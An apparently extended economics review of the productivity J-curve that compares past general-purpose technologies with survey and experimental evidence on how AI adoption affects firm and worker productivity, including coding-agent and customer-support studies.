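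The small size of the investment in computers explains part of the paradox. Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew 15% a year. In growth accounting, multiplying each income share by its growth rate gives a combined contribution of about 0.26 percentage points of growth a year (0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15). Computers were common in offices but still a small part of the capital stock. Their share of the services that businesses got from equipment rose from about 0.6% in 1979 to 13.8% in 1990.

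*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares computers and communications technology with steam in Britain and electricity in the United States. The contribution of computers and communications was already relatively large before 1995, and Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected a larger contribution sooner.

But a small contribution from computers can't explain why TFP growth nearly stopped. David argues that companies were using computers in ways that did little for efficiency. Many bought personal computers and used them as terminals for the mainframes they already had, much as factories had added electric motors to their old shafts. General-purpose software also created new work. Someone writing a business letter now had to deal with style sheets, file storage and equipment problems, and could spend as long on the letter as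 before. Companies rarely measured any of this. Output figures also left out some benefits, such as being able to book a flight at any hour.

Data on individual firms showed gains earlier than the national figures did. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) related growth in computer use to growth in output and productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much as a normal return on the investment would predict when growth was measured over one year, and up to five times as much when it was measured over five to seven years.

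Computers rarely last long enough to become five times as useful, so something else must have been growing alongside them. If a firm built four dollars of new processes and skills for every dollar of computers, and earned a normal return on all five dollars, a researcher who counted only the computers would measure a return five times too high. Those uncounted processes and skills are the hidden capital in the J-curve theory. The fivefold figure is the top of the range. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the study, put returns over seven years at two to five times those over one year.

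Data errors could account for some of the difference, because recording a purchase in the wrong year hides much of the one-year relationship but matters little over seven years. Successful firms may also buy more computers because they are growing. Even so, the pattern is consistent with reorganisation taking years, and it comes from the period when the national figures were weakest. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue in *Beyond Computation*, a paper first circulated in 1998, that the link between computers and productivity emerged well before the national figures improved.

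### The resurgence and its end

From 1995 to 2004, US output per hour grew about twice as fast as in the previous two decades. Economists first attributed the speedup to both making and using computers. Computer and chip makers were rapidly becoming more efficient, which raised total factor productivity (TFP) directly. Other companies were buying more computing power per worker, which counts as capital deepening. Falling prices sped this up, because the same spending buys 43% more computing when the quality-adjusted price falls 30%.

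The best-known estimate is by Sichel and Stephen Oliner, both then at the Federal Reserve. In 2000 they found that output per hour had grown about one percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Greater use of information technology and more efficient production of computers together accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The estimate is an accounting breakdown, so it doesn't show what would have happened without computers. It also assumes that each dollar of computers earned a normal return, so any extra gain from reorganising would be counted in the unexplained third.

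Business spending on information technology dropped after 2000, yet productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. Reorganisation from the late 1990s may have been paying off late, as the J-curve theory would predict. But companies were also cutting costs after a recession, and some of the growth may have come from progress that had little to do with computers. National data aren't enough to determine which of these mattered most.

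The productivity boost from computers lasted about a decade, and smartphones and cloud computing did not bring it back. In a Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels describe rapid TFP growth for 25 years after the Second World War, a slump from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, an internet-driven recovery for about ten years, and slow growth since.

Manufacturing did even worse. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, find that its productivity growth fell from 3.3% a year between 1987 and 2010 to −0.3% a year between 2010 and 2023. They trace the problem to 2000, when output stopped growing, and blame imports that closed American plants. DeLong (2025), in *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?*, argues that better price measures would make the record since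 1990 look much brighter, especially for computers and electronics. DeLong still finds a real slowdown after the 2008 financial crisis, and a wider gap between high-tech industries and the rest of manufacturing than the official figures show.

### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on which dates one chooses.

| Technology | Start | Payoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | About 1770, James Watt's improved engine | About 1870, peak contribution to growth | About 100 years |
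| Electric motors, all US manufacturing | 1883, probable first use in a factory | 1919, start of the decade of fast TFP growth | 36 years |
| Electric motors, US counties near hydropower | 1883, as above | 1900, first census after 1890 | 17 years or less |
| Computers, whole US economy | 1951, first commercial computers | 1995, start of faster growth in output per hour | 44 years |
| Computers, counted from the microprocessor | 1971, first microprocessor on sale | 1995, as above | 24 years |
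| Computers, large US firms | Year of the firm's investment | Longest periods studied, when the contribution was largest | 5 to 7 years |

The steam dates come from *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), which finds that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and reached its potential only after 1850, when high-pressure engines arrived. Counting to 1850 would give a delay of about 80 years instead of 100.

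The other dates are just as flexible. The 1919 date for electricity is a census year, so the turning point could have come a few years earlier or later. Counting from 1899, when motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery, would shorten the delay to 20 years. Counting computers from the IBM personal computer of 1981 would give a delay of 14 years. Depending on the dates chosen, these precedents can support either a short or a long wait for AI to pay off.

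The national figures for the delay include the time the technology took to improve, become cheap and spread, as well as the time firms needed to reorganise. The five to seven years for computers cover only firms that had already invested, so they are the better guide to when a company that adopts AI might see its largest gains. Predicting when national productivity will rise also requires an estimate of how quickly other companies will adopt AI.

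### Weaknesses of the comparison

Electrification explains only part of the 1920s boom. Manufacturing TFP rose 76% over the decade, by Kendrick's estimates. If no factory had unit drive in 1919, every factory had it by 1929 and each gained 30%, the upper end of Crocker's usual range, electrification would account for a little under half of the increase in logs (0.26 out of 0.57). This overstates how far unit drive spread, although some plants reported gains above 30% and redesigned machines may have added more. Ford's moving assembly methods, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes were spreading at the same time. Most of these worked better with electricity, so their effects are hard to separate from those of electrification.

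David and Wright report that British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, having caught up quickly once the country built a national grid. British manufacturing TFP grew 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War, but this was less than half the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think American firms gained more because they had long experience of high wages and could hire many workers with a high-school education. If so, adoption alone is a poor guide to how much a country will gain from a technology.

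The electric boom was also broader than the computer boom. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright contrast this widespread acceleration with the scattered gains of the 1970s and 1980s. In 2001, the McKinsey Global Institute found that six industries, including retail, wholesale and chip making, accounted for nearly all of the net increase in productivity growth after 1995. Gains and losses in the other industries roughly cancelled out. A technology can therefore be used almost everywhere and still raise productivity noticeably in only a few industries.

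Steam's effect on annual growth came after a long delay, but Crafts finds that it was modest compared with that of computers and communications technology. A general-purpose technology may not produce a surge like that of the 1920s, even after a long delay.

Some of the numerical parallels are probably coincidences. The share of factory power that came from motors on the shop floor grew 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services of business equipment grew 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. But David extrapolated the computer series beyond 1992, and that series adjusts for quality improvements, while the motor series counts only horsepower. David warns against reading much into the match and says that nobody can predict the path of a new technology from that of an old one.

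The comparison also leaves out technologies that disappointed. Economists study steam, electricity and computers because they eventually mattered, so every delay in the table ends in a payoff. David mentions the early promise that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter, which it never became. If researchers in 1955 had used the history of electricity to predict when nuclear power would transform industry, they might have estimated the delay carefully and still been wrong about the outcome. The table shows that large gains can follow a long delay, but not how often they do.

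In 2000, David wrote that portable devices built for particular tasks, electronic transactions between companies, and working from home could bring faster and more widespread productivity growth, but he cautioned that this was not guaranteed. All three have since become common. Productivity grew quickly for about four more years, but then its growth slowed.

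## What businesses and workers report in surveys

Surveys are the main source on how fast AI is spreading, but published US adoption rates for autumn 2025 ranged from 10% to 78%, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions. Survey results are much more consistent in showing that most users use AI lightly. Managers also report larger gains from AI than their own revenue and headcount figures imply, and the J-curve is one possible explanation.

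### The adoption curve

David's rule for when a technology adds most to productivity assumed that adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Economists usually describe the curve with the logistic formula:

share using the technology at time t = K / (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use the technology. The midpoint m is the date when adoption reaches half of that ceiling, and b sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, or about nine years when b = 0.5.

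The economist Zvi Griliches made this method standard in a 1957 study of hybrid corn, which American farmers adopted at very different times and speeds. He fitted a separate curve to each region and found that where hybrid seed added more to profits, farmers switched faster and more of them eventually switched. The starting date depended mostly on when seed companies found it worthwhile to breed varieties for the region. If AI spreads in the same way, cheaper tokens will speed up adoption only to the extent that they raise the profit from using AI. They probably won't raise it much at the median firm, which spends so little on tokens.

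A few years of data can't show where AI adoption will level off. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, reports that the US Census Bureau found 17.3% of businesses using AI in November 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the latest reading is 25.0%. If the two readings are treated as a year apart, both curves below fit them exactly.

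| Assumed ceiling | Speed (b) | One year from now | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 0.47 | 35% | 46% | 77% |
| Half of businesses | 0.64 | 33% | 39% | 48% |

The two forecasts differ by two points for next year and by 29 points for five years from now. Adoption could level off at a low rate. Goldschlag notes that 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot was installed.

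Among workers, AI is spreading faster than computers did. The share of employed adults who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. The share who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If every worker eventually uses both, AI's logistic growth rate is about three times that of computers. Workers had to wait for an employer to buy a computer, but many can open a chatbot in a browser.

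### What counts as using AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey questions about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. Until late 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. Goldschlag reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3%.

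Interviews with respondents had shown why the old question undercounted AI use. Some owners answered no because they didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these findings from a Census document. It also reports that a Census economist opposed changing the question because it meant starting the data series again.

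In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that the new wording raised the reported adoption rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A factory that used AI only to write job advertisements would have answered no before November 2025 and yes afterwards. Treating the two series as one therefore shows a surge that did not happen, mostly in industries that make physical goods.

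Under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It has since risen to 25.0%, 2.3 points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Lichtenberg reports that use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and that growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. In May, about 14% of retailers used AI. Of all businesses, 28.2% expect to use AI six months from now.

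The results also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

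Allen compares the Census figures with two other surveys from November 2025. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives, firms that had adopted some form of AI employed 78% of the workforce, and firms that used language models employed 54%. In the Real-Time Population Survey, run by three economists, 41% of workers said they had used generative AI at work. Allen treats the executive figure as an upper bound on access to AI because it counts every employee of a firm that uses AI anywhere, including those who never use it.

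The polling company Gallup also asks workers, but counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year as a user. By that definition, 53% of US employees were users in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 32% used AI a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily.

| Who answered | Date | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, old Census question | September 2025 | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | 10% of businesses |
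| Businesses, new Census question | November 2025 | Any business function, past two weeks | 17.3% of businesses |
| Senior executives, Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | Any AI at the firm | Firms employing 78% of workers |
| Workers, Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Generative AI at work | 41% of workers |
| Ramp's payment records | December 2025 | Paying for AI | 46.6% of its business customers |
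| Workers, Gallup | August 2026 | At work, a few times a year or more | 53% of employees |
| Workers, Gallup | August 2026 | At work, daily | 16% of employees |

Survey results depend as much on who is sampled as on how the questions are worded. Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact* puts AI use at 76% among small-business owners in the bank's 10,000 Small Businesses network, while the Census survey found that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used it. Owners who join a bank's business programme are probably more interested in new tools than most. Ramp attributes its higher figure to better data, since it observes payments instead of surveying firms, but its customers are not a random sample of businesses either.

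Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted for the Census survey answered its special AI questionnaire of late 2025 and early 2026, although that still came to roughly 117,000 responses. Nobody knows whether AI users were more or less likely to reply.

The best comparison here for Europe is a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 70% of the firms surveyed actively used AI. This figure is best compared with the Atlanta Fed's 78%, since executives answered both surveys, rather than with the Census Bureau's 25%, which would wrongly suggest that the other countries are far ahead of the United States.

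### How much work AI touches

Estimating AI's effect on productivity requires knowing how much of the work AI touches and how much time it saves, as well as the adoption rate. Suppose that 25% of firms use AI for 10% of their hours, and that it cuts the time for that work by 20%. If those firms account for a quarter of all working hours, total hours fall by 0.5% (0.25 × 0.10 × 0.20). Large firms use AI more, so the firms that use it probably account for more than a quarter of hours. At the ratio that Bonney and colleagues found (32% to 18%), they would account for about 44%, and total hours would fall by 0.9%.

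The Real-Time Population Survey measures the same quantities directly. In the second quarter of 2026, workers reported that generative AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. Both figures are higher than in the example, partly because people also use AI at firms that do not report using it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

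The FRED Blog's figures, which come from this survey, also show whether individual users are doing more with AI:

| | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours assisted, as a share of users' hours | 14.5% | 16.1% |
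| Hours saved, as a share of users' hours | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The last two rows divide the hours by the number of users, which assumes that users work average hours. The average user saved a little over two hours in a 40-hour week at both dates. Almost all the growth in time saved therefore came from new users, even though AI became much cheaper over the period. Newer users may use AI less than early users do, which would hide some increase in use among the early users.

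If workers turned all the saved time into output, the increase from 1.6% to 2.2% would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. But people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and some will have spent the saved time on other things.

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the other seven industries.

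OpenAI's account records don't depend on people's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations, up to March 2026. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors. Among listed American companies, the median customer had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees at companies without an account. Some companies without an account will have bought AI from a rival, so the true difference between AI users and non-users could be larger.

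The text that ChatGPT generated for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had signed up by June 2025, so existing customers accounted for about half of the increase. This looks like a larger increase in use among existing adopters than the workers' survey shows. But longer answers add to the total without necessarily saving more time, and firms that buy enterprise contracts are among the most committed to AI.

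Six months after these organisations signed up, engineers and technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, executives 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. Many users had no usable job title in the records. Trainees and other early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average.

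Companies that had built up more overhead spending per employee by 2021, such as on management, sales and administration, were more likely to become customers. Economists often use this spending as a rough measure of organisational capital, so the pattern fits the theory that AI needs complementary investment. When Chatterji and colleagues left out technology and research-heavy companies, the link was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

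### Why some firms do not use AI

Price is not among the main reasons American executives give for not investing in AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Those whose firms had not invested in AI mostly cited immature technology, untrained staff, privacy, and doubts about what AI could do. In the March version of the paper, 42% called the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce was not yet trained to use it.

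Smaller businesses are more likely to see no use for AI. The Independent Tribune, a local newspaper, reported that about 63% of North Carolina businesses that did not plan to use AI within six months said it was not applicable to what they did. Lack of knowledge and concerns about privacy or security were the next most common reasons, and lack of relevance was a bigger barrier than cost.

Cost did matter for an earlier kind of AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census survey of about 28,500 factories, of which 22.8% used any AI in 2021. Managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers. Industrial AI often has to be fitted to a plant's own machines and data, which is expensive, whereas an office can try a chatbot for the price of a subscription.

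In Griliches's terms, an owner who calls AI "not applicable" expects roughly zero profit from adopting it, and cheaper tokens do not change that expectation. Better models or better information might. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff in which firms that received information about AI's effect on productivity changed their expectations and became more likely to adopt it. Some owners may also be wrong about their own firms, since the Census interviews found people who had said they were not using AI but were.

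Falling prices can still help indirectly, because businesses can get a better model for the same money, and better models may eventually resolve the complaint that the technology is immature. Executives' answers suggest that they will notice the improvement in what AI can do but hardly notice a saving.

### What firms say they have gained

Most firms in Baslandze's survey were spending little on AI. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee. The median larger firm expected to spend $300,000, or $258 per employee. Smaller firms put 65% of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and larger firms put in 54%. The rest went to hardware and in-house development. Baslandze and colleagues describe the spending on subscriptions, services and training as renting intangible capital from the companies that build AI.

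*AI, productivity, and work*, a later summary of the study, estimates that capital deepening (more capital per worker) accounts for only about 15% of the near-term productivity gains that these firms attribute to AI. That makes the early years of AI look unlike the computer boom of the 1990s, when companies bought their own machines. Firms reported larger gains where they had invested to improve products or reach customers. Cutting labour costs had no reliable link to gains, though it mattered somewhat more at larger firms.

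Few firms have cut staff because of AI. Bonney and colleagues put the share at 2%. The executives Baslandze surveyed expected AI to lower total US employment by about 500,000 in 2026, or less than 0.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 260,000 to 740,000. Larger firms expected cuts and smaller ones expected to add a few jobs.

The executives reported how much AI had changed output per worker, and also how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue gives roughly the implied growth in revenue per worker. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its employment by 0.5%, the implied gain is about 1.5%.

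| Change in output per worker due to AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Gap | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

The four-country survey supports the lower figures. Over 80% of its firms reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity in the past three years. If a fifth of firms had gained, their average gain would have to be 9% to produce an overall average of 1.8%, but only 3% to produce 0.6%. This is only a rough check because the two surveys cover different firms and periods.

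In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. Only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation worked. According to the J-curve theory, the large gains come from that kind of change, which most organisations do not appear to have made yet.

### Why reported gains exceed implied gains

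Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delay. A firm may improve its products or serve customers better this year but collect the extra revenue only later. They compare this with the Solow paradox and cite the J-curve. The executives' forecasts are consistent with a one-year delay, since the implied gain for 2026 is 1.8%, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. But the same executives made the 2026 forecast, so optimism could also explain the match. According to the paper, the executives' past forecasts of their firms' total sales have been accurate, but it is harder to predict how much of next year's sales will be due to AI.

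The J-curve in its strict form, as an accounting error, can't easily explain the whole gap. It would mean that the missing 1.2% is work that staff did for their own firm, such as redesigning processes, instead of for customers. A firm with the sample's median revenue ($46 million) and headcount (118) has revenue of about $390,000 per employee. For this hidden investment to account for a gap of 1.2 points, it would have to rise by about $4,700 per employee in one year. At $60 an hour, that is 78 hours, or about two weeks of each employee's time, on top of the internal work the firm was already doing.

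Firms that plan to spend around $300 per employee on AI are unlikely to be reorganising on that scale. Even if each dollar spent on AI came with nine dollars of hidden investment, as the multiplier for computers implies, and all of that investment were new that year, it would cover only about half to two thirds of the gap.

Falling prices could account for some of the rest. Suppose an accounting firm's staff use AI to prepare 2% more tax returns, and competition forces the firm to cut its fees by 2%. Output per worker has risen but revenue per worker has not, because the gain has gone to the firm's customers. National statisticians adjust revenue for price changes, so they could in principle record a gain that does not appear in the executives' revenue figures.

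The rival explanation is that managers overestimate what AI has done. Allen points out that senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as a success, and that they expect larger productivity gains than their workers do. Many also have little direct experience with AI. In the four-country survey, executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all.

The survey's answer format could also make a very small gap look large. Executives chose from ranges, and Baslandze and colleagues converted each range to its midpoint. An increase of 1% to 5% became 3%, and "little to no change" became zero. Suppose AI raised a firm's output per worker by 1.2% and its revenue by 0.8%, with no change in staff. The executive would choose the 1–5% range for output and "little to no change" for revenue, and the firm would show a gap of 3 points instead of 0.4. Midpoints can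 also hide real gaps, but firms with output gains just above 1% and revenue gains just below it would push the average gap up.

Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, according to Yotzov and colleagues. Their output and employment figures imply a productivity gain of about 1.5%, close to the stated 1.4%, which suggests that a gap between stated and implied gains is not inevitable. Their productivity forecast works out to about 0.5% a year, far below the 3.0% that executives in Baslandze's survey expected for 2026 alone. Employees in the four-country survey expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

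Overestimation and the answer format could plausibly produce most of the gap, while delay and lower prices may explain part of it. Repeating the survey would help separate these explanations. If the delay is about a year, the gain implied by revenue and employment should reach about 3% in 2027, the figure that executives reported directly for 2026. If the implied gain stays well below that while executives keep reporting large gains, overestimation is the better explanation.

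## What controlled experiments show about task speed

Experiments can check managers' claims about AI by comparing work done with it to similar work done without it. Most find that AI speeds up particular tasks. In the main studies, tools from 2020 to 2023 produced gains of 15% to 26%, and newer tools probably produce larger ones. The gains usually appear within weeks, so individual workers show little sign of a J-curve. But much of the time saved on individual tasks doesn't lead to faster completion of the whole product.

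### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. Mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave agents an assistant that used a GPT model of the time to suggest replies, which they could use, edit or ignore.

The company had too few trainers to start everyone at once, so people on the same team got access to the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared the change in each agent's output with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, about 2.27 instead of 1.97. Managers chose the order, so this was not a randomised trial. But a pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random, gave similar results for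 the 22 the researchers could identify as having had access.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth did not speed up, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service staff at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how the best agents work.

The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. Agents' only training was a three-hour online session. At 15% more output per hour, an agent makes up those three hours in 20 hours of work, so any dip in an agent's own output lasted less than a week. The company that sold the assistant did most of the preparation by training the model on past chats, including those of the best agents.

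### Coding with autocomplete

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomised trials from 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the developer typed. The main measure was completed pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the program. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

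The interval is wide partly because many invited developers ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two more emails about five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on actual users. For example, if invited developers complete 5% more tasks, and the invitation led a fifth of them to use the tool, the effect on those users is about 25%.

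Code quality may have suffered. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of research up to March 2026, reports that the share of successful attempts to compile code fell by 5.5 percentage points. Imas reads this as a sign of more guessing and checking.

### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, has run two trials in which it randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. In the trial from early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source programs they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to Imas.

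Sixteen people is a small sample, but their mistaken beliefs support the suspicion that executives overestimate their firms' gains from AI. Some of the slowdown may come from the choice of tasks. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks from the study that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). If both trials were right about the returning developers, a task that took them 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it in the first trial and 82 minutes in the second.

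METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Recording time was harder too, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks were probably of that kind.

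People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long seven staff members' tasks would have taken without AI. It found time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold on tasks where they used an agent, but its author thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

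### What agents changed

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of newer tools, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, available since early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a finished pull request.

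Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied developers who chose when to adopt AI coding tools, so their study is not an experiment. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

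People may also adopt new tools just as they get busier, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To test for this, the study applied the same method to two tools without AI. Adopting one had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting the other was followed by a 23% increase. Busyness could therefore explain much of the autocomplete result but only a small part of the result for agents.

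### Whether users improve with practice

The figures for commits show almost the opposite of a J-curve for individual workers, in which output would fall when they started using AI and rise as they learned.

| Increase in weekly commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Supervised agents | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Claude Code only | 186% | 140% | 199% |
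| Autonomous agents | 85% | 44% | 34% |

Developers produced a burst of commits when they first tried a tool, and the increase then shrank. For Claude Code it later grew again, probably mostly because the models improved rather than because users learned to use the tool better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked only people who adopted Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release, and their output rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. The data on adopters end in December 2025, so this year's models may have raised output further.

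METR's two trials are weak evidence that developers slow down when they start using AI and then speed up with practice. Ten developers were slower with AI in the first trial and apparently faster in the second, where they also did better than the newcomers. But their tools had improved between the trials, the two groups worked on different kinds of projects, and the intervals overlap widely.

Practice with AI can teach people the job. When the customer-support assistant failed, agents who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for only one month were hardly faster, and those who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no improvement. Delegating everything to AI may hinder learning. Imas describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI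 finished only about two minutes sooner and scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for those without. Among those with AI, the engineers who asked it to explain things scored better than those who had it do the work.

### From a faster task to a finished product

Suppose a software company needs 100 days of work for each release: 30 for coding, 20 for code review, and 50 for design, testing and meetings. If AI lets its developers write code 50% faster, the same code takes 20 days.

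| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total days | Releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | |
| Coding 50% faster | 20 | 20 | 50 | 90 | +11% |
| Review also takes 20% longer | 20 | 24 | 50 | 94 | +6% |
| A third of the time saved goes to other things | 20 | 24 | 52 | 96 | +4% |

Most of the loss occurs because AI affects only a small share of the work. If coding took no time, a release would still take 70 days, and the company could make at most 43% more releases. In general, if AI affects a share s of the work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

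Review often takes longer because there is more code to check and the reviewer did not see how it was written. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites records of more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%, but the organisations delivered no more software. The figures are second-hand, but they match the complaint that review has become the bottleneck.

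The table also assumes that the same people can do any part of the work. If separate staff review the code and are already fully busy, faster coding only lengthens their queue. Releases don't increase, and the company can't get the full 11%, until it moves people from coding to reviewing. In the J-curve theory, this kind of reorganisation is a hidden investment.

Time saved may also never turn into extra output. Imas describes Humlum and Vestergaard's study of 25,000 Danish workers. At firms that supplied chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers found no effect on hours worked or pay, and ruled out changes larger than 2%. Some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

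The GitHub study shows how gains shrink at each stage of producing software:

| Increase in output, weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
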